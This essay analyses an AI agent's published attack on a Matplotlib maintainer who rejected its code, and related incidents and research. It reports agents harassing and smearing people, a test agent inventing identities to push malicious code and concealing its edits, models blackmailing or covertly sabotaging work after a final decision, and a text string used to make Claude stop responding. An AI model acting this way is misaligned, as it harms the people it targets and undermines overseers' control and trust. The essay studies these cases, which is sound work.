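Feenberg's standard is the right one for certainty, but probably no one can meet it now. Shambaugh's 75% estimate is reasonable, but a somewhat lower one would be equally defensible, because so much of the evidence that no one ordered the attack comes from the operator.

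### Does the answer matter?

Shambaugh has argued since the first week that it doesn't matter much whether the agent acted on its own, which he calls "a distinction with little difference" on The Shamblog. In his view, if a person ordered the attack, then targeted harassment is now easy and very hard to trace, and if nobody did, then software attacked a person who got in its way. He later added that if an agent can start behaving this way by accident, somebody could easily make one do it on purpose.

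That last argument is sound, but the reverse doesn't follow. An agent that writes an attack when told to may never do so unprompted. If the operator did order the attack, the incident shows that a model would help with harassment, but it is weak evidence of what the thousands of other OpenClaw agents will do when a maintainer closes their pull requests.

Whether the agent acted on its own makes little difference to the person attacked. The post contains the same accusations and takes the same effort to answer either way. But a target who learned that a person had ordered the attack would have more reason to worry. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that because he already knew the author was an AI agent, he understood that the rant did not come from an obsessive human who might want to hurt him physically.

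How much the operator is to blame depends on whether the agent acted on its own. A commenter called ag argued on The Shamblog that who did it is "very important", and that the AI community benefits from blurring the line between deliberate misuse and innocent error. An operator who orders an attack intends the harm, while one who never checks on the agent is careless. This operator is partly to blame either way, because he told the agent not to ask him and left it running after hearing of the trouble.

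Whether the agent acted on its own also affects who should expect to be attacked. Attacks that people order will tend to target people with enemies, and their number will depend on how many operators are malicious. If agents attack unprompted, the number depends on how many of them run with little supervision and how often someone turns them down. Maintainers would then be unusually exposed, because they turn down code every day. Laboratory tests have produced coercive behavior in models that were not told to coerce anyone, so the possibility of unprompted attacks is worth taking seriously whether or not a person ordered this one.

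Different causes also call for different remedies. Requiring a person to approve each public post would help with a careless operator, but a malicious one would approve the attack. Being able to trace an agent to its owner would do more to deter that kind of operator.

A model that refused to write attacks would help whether the agent acted on its own or a person directed it. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests when used through their own websites. Ag doubted that this means much, because a person could ask for an emotional response to discrimination without mentioning an attack. An agent can frame the task for itself in the same way, and MJ Rathbun's post did present the rejection as prejudice.

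One Hacker News user argued that this framing was the real problem. People generally approve of calling out hypocrisy and discrimination, the user wrote, and the agent did so after misreading why Shambaugh had rejected its code. On this view, agents mostly need to make fewer mistakes. Greater accuracy would probably have prevented this post, since there was no discrimination to call out. It would help less if someone had made a real but minor mistake, because an agent could get every fact right and still publish a disproportionate attack.

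OpenClaw has since changed its default template to tell agents: "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." This is more specific than the old advice to be careful, but it might not have stopped MJ Rathbun from publishing the attack post, because its operator had asked for frequent blog posts about its dealings on GitHub.

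## What harm can such an attack do, and what limits it?

An attack post can distress its target, damage their reputation for years, or pressure them into accepting code they would otherwise refuse. Shambaugh suffered little harm of any kind. But he was unusually well prepared, and reporters wanted to cover the story because it was new, so his experience may be a poor guide to what would happen to others.

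### From public record to search result

An attacker first needs material about the target. MJ Rathbun got Shambaugh's record as a contributor with two commands. Writing under a pseudonym may not offer much protection. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a test that began with profiles of known people. A language model removed links and account handles from the profiles but left details such as interests and institutions. AI agents then searched the web to identify the people, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

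The attacker then uses the record to invent a motive. MJ Rathbun's post presented a merged 25% speedup as evidence of hypocrisy, though the merge means little on its own. Anyone can quickly confirm that Matplotlib merged the change, but to see why the comparison was unfair, a reader has to know what a good first issue is, who found the improvement and what the project's rules were. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh calls this the "bullshit asymmetry principle": refuting a false claim takes far more work than making it. Agents widen the gap because they can write accusations with almost no effort, while a person still spends a day on the rebuttal.

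Next, the attacker titles the post with a name that people will search for. MJ Rathbun used Shambaugh's full name. In WTOP's *Are you ready for AI to defame you online?*, Shambaugh says the post was on the first page of Google results for his name a day later.

After that, other people and AI systems can repeat the claims without further effort from the attacker. In Shambaugh's example, he applies for a job, someone in human resources asks ChatGPT to look him up, and it finds the post and reports that he is a prejudiced hypocrite.

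### Do chatbots repeat what they find?

A chatbot with web search can pick up a claim from a single page. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) made up 56 stories on subjects with little or nothing online, such as a claim that small aircraft are always red. They published one page about each story and later asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page turned up in 31% of the 504 answers. Of the answers that drew on its content, 73% included no warning that the claim was doubtful.

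The choice of website mattered most. Pages on an established site turned up in 56% of answers. Pages on new GitHub Pages sites, the free hosting that MJ Rathbun's blog used, turned up in 29% of answers if the researchers had submitted them to Google and in none if they had not. An attack published on an obscure new blog may therefore never reach a chatbot. MJ Rathbun's post had an advantage because the agent linked to it from a Matplotlib thread and news of it then spread widely.

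Chatbots gave more warnings when asked skeptical questions, but such questions did not reliably keep the planted page out of their answers. Among answers that used the page's content, 41% flagged it when the question was skeptical, compared with 16% when it was neutral. A recruiter screening many applications would probably ask a neutral question.

These results don't apply directly to accusations against people. The stories were about invented topics, the questions contained the planted terms, and Guerra and colleagues did not test what happens when reliable pages compete with the false one. Shambaugh had a blog and years of public work for a chatbot to find, so someone with almost nothing online under their name would be closer to the test.

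Real people have also been affected. In 2023 Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. According to *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025), chatbots from other companies then began adding hostile remarks to their descriptions of him, and Meta's Llama 3 produced a long rant that ended "I hate Kevin Roose". This probably happened because articles about Sydney had entered the models' training data. If so, taking down a web page would not have fixed the problem.

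Roose found out from screenshots that friends and readers sent him, and Shambaugh from a link that MJ Rathbun sent him. If an agent published an attack without telling its target, the target might never learn why a job application had failed.

Complaining to the company may not help much either. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) summarizes a 2025 lawsuit in which the activist Robby Starbuck alleged that Meta's model generated false claims that he had taken part in the January 6 Capitol riot and been arrested. He also alleged that Meta refused to correct the record and that the model kept repeating the claims.

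Some newer models are more careful. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the model refused in the vast majority of cases when its developers tried to get it to invent a lawsuit against a real person or give a private person a false biography. Results varied a lot by language and by name. The test covered only what the model makes up, but a chatbot that finds an attack post has a source to cite and might repeat a claim it would never have invented.

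Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research his own case, and their safety filters often ended the chat. Two readers of The Shamblog attributed Claude's refusals to a string of text that makes Claude stop responding, which people had been posting all over MJ Rathbun's GitHub pages. The refusals may therefore not be evidence of how Claude handles accusations, or of any protection against them.

Agents can spread an accusation more directly. In one experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher posed as an agent's owner, made up a serious accusation against a named person and told the agent to warn others. The agent emailed its whole mailing list and other people. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but its account there happened to be suspended.

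### Did readers believe it?

On 13 February Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen across the internet sided with the agent. This was his impression from the comments that reached him, and people who comment are rarely typical of people who read. Some comments may not have come from people. One under his own post came from an OpenClaw agent called Ember, which took his side.

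Some commenters sided with the agent because they thought a project should accept good code from anyone, and they could hold that view without believing the agent's claims that Shambaugh was insecure or protecting a fiefdom. Probably fewer than a quarter of commenters believed those personal accusations.

Shambaugh saw more support for the agent among people sent straight to its blog than among those who had read his post or the full GitHub thread. This suggests that the attack post was persuasive on its own but much less so in context. However, people who already agreed with the agent may have been more likely to link to its blog, which would explain part of the difference.

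Research on AI persuasion doesn't settle how convincing such posts are. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some studies found AI-written messages at least as persuasive as human ones while others found the opposite, largely because the studies used different models, tasks and measures. Telling readers that an AI wrote something may not help, according to *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025). Neither paper is about accusations against a named person. Readers may be more suspicious of a personal attack than of a policy argument, or they may find it more gripping.

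### The invented quotations in Ars Technica

On the afternoon of Friday 13 February, Ars Technica published a story about the attack, written by Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor. It contained quotations, credited to Shambaugh's blog, that he had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that an agent's inaccurate claims "can become part of a persistent public record".

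Shambaugh pointed out the error on The Shamblog. Because his blog was set up to block AI scrapers, he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up the quotations. Two days later, Edwards gave a different explanation. He said he had been working in bed with a fever and had tried an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations from the post. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), the tool failed on content-policy grounds because the post mentioned harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase, which he mistook for Shambaugh's own words and didn't check against the original. He said Orland had no part in the mistake.

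Ars withdrew the whole story. TheWrap says this happened two days after publication, but 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* says it happened later the same Friday. A forum notice by an Ars staff member, which a reader copied to The Shamblog, supports the earlier date.

On 15 February the editor-in-chief of Ars, Ken Fisher, published a note calling the invented quotations "a serious failure of our standards". He apologized to readers and said that Ars had also apologized to Shambaugh. Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Ars had dismissed Edwards by the end of the month.

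The quotations probably did Shambaugh little harm, since they were close to things he believed. The retraction was riskier, because a notice saying that the story had not met Ars's standards could suggest that the attack had never happened. Shambaugh said some people had already read it that way, and he asked Ars to restore the text and explain exactly what had been wrong with it.

Even so, he sees the episode as accountability working. Ars had a reputation to protect, and its readers, who knew whom to blame, left more than 1,300 comments on its statement. The editor corrected the record within two days. Nobody could put the same pressure on MJ Rathbun, which had no career or reputation to lose and whose operator was anonymous. The contrast is fair, but the correction also depended on Shambaugh seeing the story and having an audience when he objected. People whom newspapers misquote in passing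 often don't see the story and have no audience.

### Pressure to accept code

An attack post becomes a security problem if it changes what a maintainer merges, because other software depends on that code. Shambaugh described himself as the target of an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of incidents involving AI systems, also lists the case as a manipulative attempt to get code accepted. It attributes the attack to the agent's own misalignment rather than to a malicious prompt, but the surviving evidence does not establish this.

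The pressure didn't work, and Matplotlib never merged the change. Nobody has suggested that the code was malicious. In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), Shambaugh says that people in public-facing roles like his soon develop a thick skin. A newer or more tired maintainer might give in, or leave a bad pull request open to avoid a fight.

People have put this kind of pressure on maintainers without AI. Lasse Collin was the unpaid maintainer of XZ Utils, a data-compression tool found on most Linux systems. In 2022 several accounts complained on the project's mailing list that he was too slow and urged him to share control. Collin replied that he had been struggling with his mental health. A contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had been sending useful patches, became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 hid a backdoor in new releases. Andres Freund, a Microsoft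 engineer, discovered it that March after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. Many people suspect that whoever was behind Jia Tan also ran the complaining accounts, though nobody has proved it.

That campaign worked because it was slow and mostly polite. A public attack draws attention to the disputed code, which someone hiding a backdoor wants to avoid. For software security, the more worrying use of agents is probably to nag an exhausted volunteer for two years from several friendly-looking accounts. People find it hard to stay patient for that long, but an agent can keep going with little supervision.

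### Why Shambaugh came off well

The agent's post did not upset Shambaugh much. He told WTOP that it made him laugh and read like a rant by an angry toddler with full command of English. In his first post on The Shamblog, he called "terror" the appropriate response, but he was thinking of what such agents might do next. In March he told Weiss that the agent's post had not been libelous, although he had called it defamatory a month earlier. He also said he was more excited about volunteering than before.

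Coverage largely favored him too. Willison praised his work on Matplotlib's incoming pull requests as a "thankless task", and The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* repeated his warnings at length. 404 Media doubted that anyone could tell whether an agent had acted alone, but it didn't take the agent's side. Anyone who looked him up after the first few days would have found many articles that treated him as the injured party.

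Shambaugh called himself a "uniquely well-prepared first target" and wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready." He already used coding agents and had been following OpenClaw, so he recognized what had written the post. He had been careful about what he posted under his real name, had removed his details from data brokers (companies that sell personal information) and had frozen his credit reports. He also had the skill to draft a rebuttal and could spend hours on it that same day.

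Recognizing that the post came from an agent spared him the fear that an angry person was after him, and the rebuttal gave reporters an account to work from. Guarding his personal data helped less against this post, which relied mainly on his public GitHub contributions. It would have been more useful against blackmail, where the attacker needs a secret.

He was also lucky, he told Weiss, because the agent's website identified it as an agent and its writing clearly wasn't human. He expects writing to become a less reliable clue that the author is an agent.

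Later targets also can't count on the press attention Shambaugh received. Reporters wrote about him because an agent attacking a maintainer was new. If one person used a hundred agents to attack thousands of people, as he fears, few of them would have a sympathetic article appear beside the accusation.

### Answering or ignoring

Shambaugh answered publicly, partly to protect his reputation and partly to warn people about what such agents could do. He says his rebuttal has worked "for now". The agent's post was already on Google's first page for his name, and it would have stayed there unanswered if he had said nothing. He also had the impression that readers who had seen his account were less likely to side with the agent, which is another reason to answer.

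But Shambaugh's rebuttal linked to the attack post and brought it to far more people than would otherwise have seen it. One reader of The Shamblog, nstp, called this the Streisand effect, in which trying to fight information makes it better known, and predicted that Shambaugh would be remembered as the man who shouted at an AI model. The publicity also led to the invented quotations in Ars Technica, which probably would not have run a story if he had kept quiet.

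Shambaugh's rebuttal may also have been harder for chatbots to read than for people. His blog blocked AI scrapers, and after the attack he tried to turn the block off but couldn't work out how. A chatbot looking him up that week might have been able to open the agent's website but not his.

In his case, answering was probably right. A target has less reason to reply if the attacker has few readers and does not appear in search results, because a rebuttal with a link could make the attack visible. They could wait and check searches for their name, or post a short correction where the accusation appeared. If they need a fuller reply, they can describe the accusation without linking to it and publish the reply on a page that search engines and chatbots can read.

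## Has it happened again, and how likely is it?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have documented a second AI agent publishing an attack on a named open-source maintainer who had rejected its code. The nearest case since February involved an agent that complained about Wikipedia editors. In another case, an agent being tested used fake accounts to press a real maintainer to accept malicious code. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) describes agents intruding into software infrastructure, which is a different kind of harm from an attack on somebody's reputation.

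### Later cases

Three incidents are close enough to compare with the Matplotlib case.

| Case | Target | Trigger | Evidence of autonomy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TomWikiAssist, March 2026 | Wikipedia editors | A block, then questions about who ran it | Weak; the operator may have suggested the blog posts | A conduct complaint and critical posts; the agent lost its talk page |
| HermeneuticMind, March 2026 | Nobody | Warnings and a block | Unknown; editors only suspected an agent | The account went quiet |
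| Claude Mythos 5 under test, July 2026 | A GitHub maintainer | Its code needed approval | Strong; the testers had logs and gave no order to deceive | The maintainer refused the code |

TomWikiAssist was an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's model Claude. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, it began editing articles on AI safety and forecasting in early March. Volunteer editors recognized the writing as machine-made, and one blocked the account. Several days later, the same editor asked what the agent had been for, and it answered at length on its account's discussion page. Another editor then posted a string of text meant to make Claude stop responding. The string had silenced the agent the first time it was used, but this time it failed, and the agent wrote a complaint.

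In its complaint, the agent cited Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks. It objected that an editor had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and said the stop string was targeted interference. It also described questions about its operator's identity as an attack on a private individual, although it had already volunteered a name for him. The block prevented it from filing a formal complaint, so it asked uninvolved editors to consider filing one. Editors then removed its access to the talk page.

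The agent moved to a blog on GitHub and to Moltbook. In a post called "The Interrogation", it accepted that the block was fair but portrayed the editors who had questioned it as hostile. The post left out the complaint. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent objecting that the editors had asked "whether I was real enough to have made those choices".

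This post was milder than MJ Rathbun's. The agent mostly objected to how people had treated it, and the published excerpts contain nothing like the invented thoughts that MJ Rathbun attributed to Shambaugh. Many Wikipedia editors also use pseudonyms, so an employer searching for their real name is less likely to find such a post. The complaint may have been more troublesome than the post, because it used the project's own rules against a volunteer and somebody had to read it.

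A person was also more involved. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that the operator, Bryan Jacobs, told 404 Media he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia. The editor named in the complaint found in the agent's public code history that Jacobs had changed the code between the two uses of the stop string. So the blog posts are poor evidence of an agent retaliating on its own. Jacobs's remark doesn't cover the complaint, and nobody has established whose idea the complaint was.

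HermeneuticMind, the other suspected agent on Wikipedia, ignored warnings about its edits but simply stopped when editors blocked it. This may be the usual outcome, though few people would report it.

The July incident happened during hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the simulated network it was meant to attack and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to urge one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent told a maintainer "I don’t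 think your warning is fair" and kept attacking the project even after learning that its targets were real.

The agent was trying to get its code approved and, as far as the published reports show, did not try to damage anyone's reputation. It behaved more like the accounts that wore down the XZ Utils maintainer than like MJ Rathbun. But the evidence that it acted autonomously is much stronger than in the Matplotlib case, because AISI could read a step-by-step record of what it had done.

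The conditions were unusual. AISI had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. Because of a configuration error, the agent was also told in some runs that the intended solution was off limits, which made the task nearly impossible to complete legitimately. The error can't fully explain the behavior, because the agent also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

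People have also had milder trouble with agents. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* describes receiving six emails from one agent within a minute. Nothing in the account suggests that the recipient had refused the agent anything.

### Why nobody has a count

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, but it is a poor source for counting attacks like this one. Its entry on the Matplotlib case cites six reports, four of them Shambaugh's own blog posts. If he had said nothing in public, the database might have had very little to record. Its software lists the 2016 hack of a cryptocurrency fund and two 2017 cases about how programs score text as similar incidents, while its editors list only the withdrawn Ars Technica article.

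The AI Incident Database's editors can also list a new incident as a "variant" of a known one, instead of giving it its own number, if both have the same causes, harms and AI system. A count of numbered incidents could therefore miss similar attacks. The Matplotlib entry shows no variants, but they appear only if someone submits them.

*Scheming in the wild* argues that such databases depend too heavily on news stories, which favor incidents that are new, emotional or deadly. Its researchers instead collected more than 183,000 posts from X that contained screenshots of AI conversations or links to them. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system seemed to pursue a goal its user didn't want, or to hide something. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing the subject grew 1.7-fold, so increased attention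 probably doesn't explain all of the rise.

Those 698 incidents include things like ignored instructions and deleted files, so they are not a count of attacks on people. The method also works best when the person posting can see the conversation with the agent, as its user can. A maintainer sees only the finished attack, so this kind of search could easily miss it unless the operator shares the conversation.

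On 14 November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) asked on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. He linked to one example, Shambaugh's, from nine months earlier. He said he expected both deliberate and unintentional harassment to become more common.

The lack of a second reported case is still some evidence that there hasn't been one. After February, maintainers knew this could happen and reporters were interested, as the coverage of TomWikiAssist shows. Another attack on a maintainer of a well-known library, with a link posted in the project's own thread, would probably have attracted attention. The evidence is much weaker for attacks on maintainers of small projects, who may never find the post or may not want to draw attention to it.

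### What maintainers say

Hidden cases might also turn up in maintainers' own accounts. At the EuroPython 2026 conference, the scientific software group pyOpenSci brought together fifteen maintainers of core scientific Python and Linux projects, who talked for more than two hours about how AI tools were changing their work. Wasser (2026) writes in *When the Human Disappears* that the organizers expected to hear about the time spent reviewing code, but the maintainers kept returning to the loss of human connection.

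Three complaints came up repeatedly, none of them about public smears. Maintainers often can't tell whether they are talking to a person or an agent. Contributors with AI tools can feel so self-sufficient that they never engage with the maintainers. And some contributors are "karma farming", opening many pull requests on well-known projects to improve their GitHub profiles.

That is useful evidence because the contributions to the discussion were anonymous, so a maintainer could have described an attack without drawing more attention to it. But the group had only fifteen people, and anyone an attack had driven out of open source would be unlikely to attend, though Wasser reports that some participants had left tech because of the strain of AI tools.

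Maintainers' uncertainty about who is human also harms contributors. One maintainer suspected that a contributor was an agent and pressed the point, then learned that a person had written the code the night before. Fear of agents could make such mistakes more common, and a person wrongly accused of being a bot has an understandable reason to complain in public.

Wasser has also heard of people who set up agent accounts, build trust with valid contributions and then use the accounts for harm. She describes a milder case from her own project, which is a bot that credits contributors. An account that was clearly an agent left frivolous comments and submitted dozens of pull requests within hours. She banned it and mentions no retaliation.

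Other maintainers describe similar frustrations. de Icaza complains about "Promptsplainers", people who paste a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and paste back whatever it produces. He says even an occasional encounter can fill a maintainer with rage. He also found a copy of his project in which someone had set an agent to fix every open issue in rapid succession. That person never submitted the results, so de Icaza had nothing to reject. *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, by the developer Jeff Geerling (2026), mentions the harassment of Shambaugh as one part of a wider complaint about AI's effect on open source.

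Maintainers already lose evenings to reviewing submissions, and this workload is better documented than smears, which worry people mainly because of what might happen. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compares projects' AI policies with several regulatory frameworks and finds that none of them has a structural way to protect reviewers from a flood of submissions. It cites the end of curl's bug bounty and a 2025 discussion among the developers of SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

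### Tests of blackmail and sabotage

Shambaugh's case drew attention partly because laboratory tests had already produced something like it. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes experiments from 2025 in which a model worked as an email agent for a fictional company and could read all the company's email. In the blackmail scenario, the emails revealed that a man planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The researchers tested whether the model would threaten to expose him.

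Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. The results Willison reproduces show blackmail in 96% of runs for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Fortune (2025) reported on a more extreme scenario, in which models could let an executive die by canceling an emergency alert.

The researchers described harmful behavior in scenarios where it was the model's only way to avoid replacement or achieve its goals. The stakes are much lower when a pull request is rejected, since nobody is about to delete the agent and it can move on to another project.

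Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely on the same test. Anthropic now thinks the behavior came mainly from the models' initial training on huge amounts of text, and that later safety training failed to suppress it. The safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools, so it didn't prepare the models to act as agents.

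How far to trust the result depends partly on how Anthropic fixed the problem. Training a model on examples of good behavior in similar scenarios reduced harmful behavior only from 22% to 15%. Adding the reasoning behind that behavior cut it to 3%. Anthropic achieved the same improvement with conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Those conversations don't resemble the test, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios made to resemble the test, reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

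Models can also recognize a famous test. In its report on Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, Anthropic says that the model often remarked that it was being tested, and that the company did not trust the results to represent behavior in real situations. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage, and found no harmful action in 48 runs. It concludes that a real test will need harder, less public scenarios. Even if all 48 runs had been independent trials of one model, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

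In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six companies in new scenarios. An AI system played out each scenario 20 times with each model, and another model classified the results. None of the four main case studies involves a public attack on someone who rejected an agent's work, but one begins with a refusal.

In that scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and objects to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project leader restricts its permission to post in the discussion and tells it the decision is final. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment appeared to work but changed nothing. It admitted this only when the leader asked pointed questions.

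Only one other model, Kimi K2.6, acted covertly, and it did so only once. Open interference was common, though. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, put the work on hold or changed it without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and told the team. An agent that overrides a refusal openly is easier to deal with, but it still hasn't accepted the refusal.

In another scenario, which came closer to a public accusation, GPT-5.5 was working on a startup founder's laptop and found evidence that he was misleading investors. In one run, it passed the evidence to a lawyer and, after the founder had told it to stop, warned the investors not to rely on his figures. Its accusation was well founded, unlike MJ Rathbun's.

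There is little evidence about OpenClaw agents in particular. Lynch and colleagues saw the same kind of sabotage from Gemini 3.1 Pro when it played an OpenClaw agent facing shutdown. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the agent that spread a false accusation was following a person's instructions. Nobody seems to have published the obvious test, in which researchers would give OpenClaw agents a blog and a range of personality files, reject their code many times and count how often they attack the reviewer.

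### Why test rates are not field rates

A test rate is the share of runs in which a model misbehaves when placed in the scenario. Estimating a real-world rate also requires knowing how often such situations arise. If a model retaliates in half of test runs, but only one real rejection in 100,000 resembles the scenario, it would retaliate after about one in 200,000 real rejections.

Lynch and colleagues also adjusted their scenarios until they found failures, mainly using a few of the models, so the rates depend partly on which models they used to develop the scenarios. With only 20 runs, a model that never misbehaved could still have a true rate of around 16% by the statistical method they use. They warn readers not to rank models by these figures.

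AISI's July exercise gives a rate for actions that reached real people, but it has the same limitation. The task was hacking, and safeguards were off. Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models never did in 44 runs. Constantin reports that newer models began the same attack far less often when Anthropic replayed the situation.

Tests can also make models look safer than they are, if a model behaves well because the situation looks like a test. OpenClaw operators can choose any model and rewrite its personality, so a perfect score for Claude is weak evidence of how an agent running on another model would behave.

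### A rough estimate

The other approach is to divide the one known attack by the number of times maintainers have rejected an agent's code. Nobody knows that number, but published data give a starting point. *VeeReview* (2026) describes a dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined the closed ones from projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks) and found that maintainers had rejected 4,274 of 11,048, or 39%. A study of agents' bug fixes, cited in *VeeReview*, found a rejection rate of 46%.

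Applying those two rates to the whole dataset gives about 360,000 to 430,000 rejections. One known attack in roughly 400,000 rejections is about 2.5 per million.

This is not a proper rate, because the attack isn't in the dataset. The pull requests date from 2025 and come from coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex, Devin and GitHub Copilot, which people usually give one task at a time, whereas MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw in 2026. The dataset also covers only some of the agent pull requests on GitHub, and agents have submitted many more since. A full count of rejections would be larger, so the rate would be lower.

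An estimate based on a single event is also very uncertain. If the number of attacks varies randomly, seeing one is compatible with an average anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6. That alone widens the estimate to a range from about one attack in 16 million rejections to one in 70,000. People are making this calculation only because an attack happened, which also tends to push the estimate up.

Under-reporting, however, makes the estimated rate too low. Including closely supervised agents also lowers it, because an agent whose operator reads everything before it goes out can't publish an attack unless the operator allows it. The rejections that matter most are those of loosely supervised agents, and nobody knows what share of the total they make up. The table shows how the rate changes under different guesses at that share, starting from 400,000 rejections and assuming that loosely supervised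 agents wrote every attack.

| True number of attacks | Per rejection, all agents | If 10% of rejections involve loosely supervised agents | If 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every attack is known) | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10 (one in ten is known) | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 100 (one in a hundred is known) | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 40 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, and the data rule out little of that range. It seems possible that there have been ten attacks. A hundred seems less likely, because an agent trying to pressure a maintainer has a reason to make sure the maintainer sees the post, so at least a few of the other 99 maintainers would probably have spoken up.

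For a maintainer who closes 100 agent pull requests a year, the figures for all agents imply a yearly chance of attack of about one in 4,000, one in 400 or one in 40, depending on which figure is used. These are averages, and the risk is concentrated among unsupervised agents. Closing a pull request from someone who used Copilot for an afternoon is probably very safe, but closing one from an unsupervised agent with its own blog could be hundreds of times riskier.

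Whether a maintainer explains a rejection might also affect the risk of an attack. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that 68% of the rejected pull requests in its sample had no clear feedback about the reason. Vanderose suggests that some projects may have a policy of closing slop without comment to avoid encouraging the submitters. MJ Rathbun built its attack on the reason Shambaugh gave. If agents only attacked after a stated reason, only about 130,000 of the 400,000 rejections would count, and one attack would mean a rate of about one in 130,000. But an agent could just as easily treat an unexplained rejection as prejudice, and nobody has tested which kind of rejection is more likely to provoke an attack.

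## How did Matplotlib respond?

Matplotlib's maintainers gave MJ Rathbun far more explanation than most rejected agents get. Shambaugh closed the pull request with a short comment. After the attack, he and another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, explained the decision at length in the same thread. By June 2026, the project had rewritten its rules on AI, which now bar agents from opening pull requests or commenting.

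### The thread

The software architect Joe Fuqua recounts in *The Agentic Smack-Down* that when Shambaugh closed the pull request, he also pointed to the discussion in the original issue. That discussion gave more explanation than the one-line reason the agent later complained about.

Shambaugh may already have been moderating that issue. According to the attack post, he hid other bots' comments there. This is a mild measure, because GitHub collapses a hidden comment but lets readers open it. If the accusation is accurate, MJ Rathbun wasn't the only bot interested in the task.

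When the agent returned with a link to its attack, the Matplotlib developer Jody Klymak replied, "Oooh. AI agents are now doing personal takedowns. What a world."

Hoffmann then gave the project's reasons. According to Fuqua, he said an agent doesn't need the practice that good first issues give newcomers. He also wrote, "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code." The number of submissions can grow almost without limit, but the number of core developers reviewing them stays small. Hoffmann noted that Matplotlib accepted AI-assisted code if a person had reviewed it before submitting it.

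The point about reviewers' workload matters more for the project as a whole, because it is a reason to turn away unsupervised agents from every issue. If teaching newcomers were the only concern, MJ Rathbun could have moved on to an ordinary issue and tried again.

Shambaugh then posted a long reply, and the agent later apologized. The maintainers eventually locked the thread. On GitHub, a lock leaves existing comments visible but stops anyone without write access to the project from adding more, so volunteers no longer have to moderate a dispute that has drawn a crowd. The agent could still publish on its own website.

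### Shambaugh's reply to the agent

Shambaugh wrote to the agent that people and agents were only starting to develop norms for dealing with each other, and added, "I will extend you grace and I hope you do the same." A reader of The Shamblog later mocked him for fighting with software when there was "NO ONE THERE".

That criticism leaves out the other people reading the thread, including Matplotlib's contributors and possibly the agent's operator. The reply also seems to have affected the apology the agent wrote next, which gave review burden, community goals and trust as good reasons for maintainers to set limits. Shambaugh had listed review burden, trust, communication and community health as goals that matter alongside speed, and the lists are so similar that the agent was probably drawing on his.

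Shambaugh said he couldn't tell whether a person had directed the attack post, but that whoever deployed an agent was responsible for its conduct. He could therefore assign responsibility without knowing how autonomous the agent was. This position had little practical effect at the time because nobody knew who had deployed the agent.

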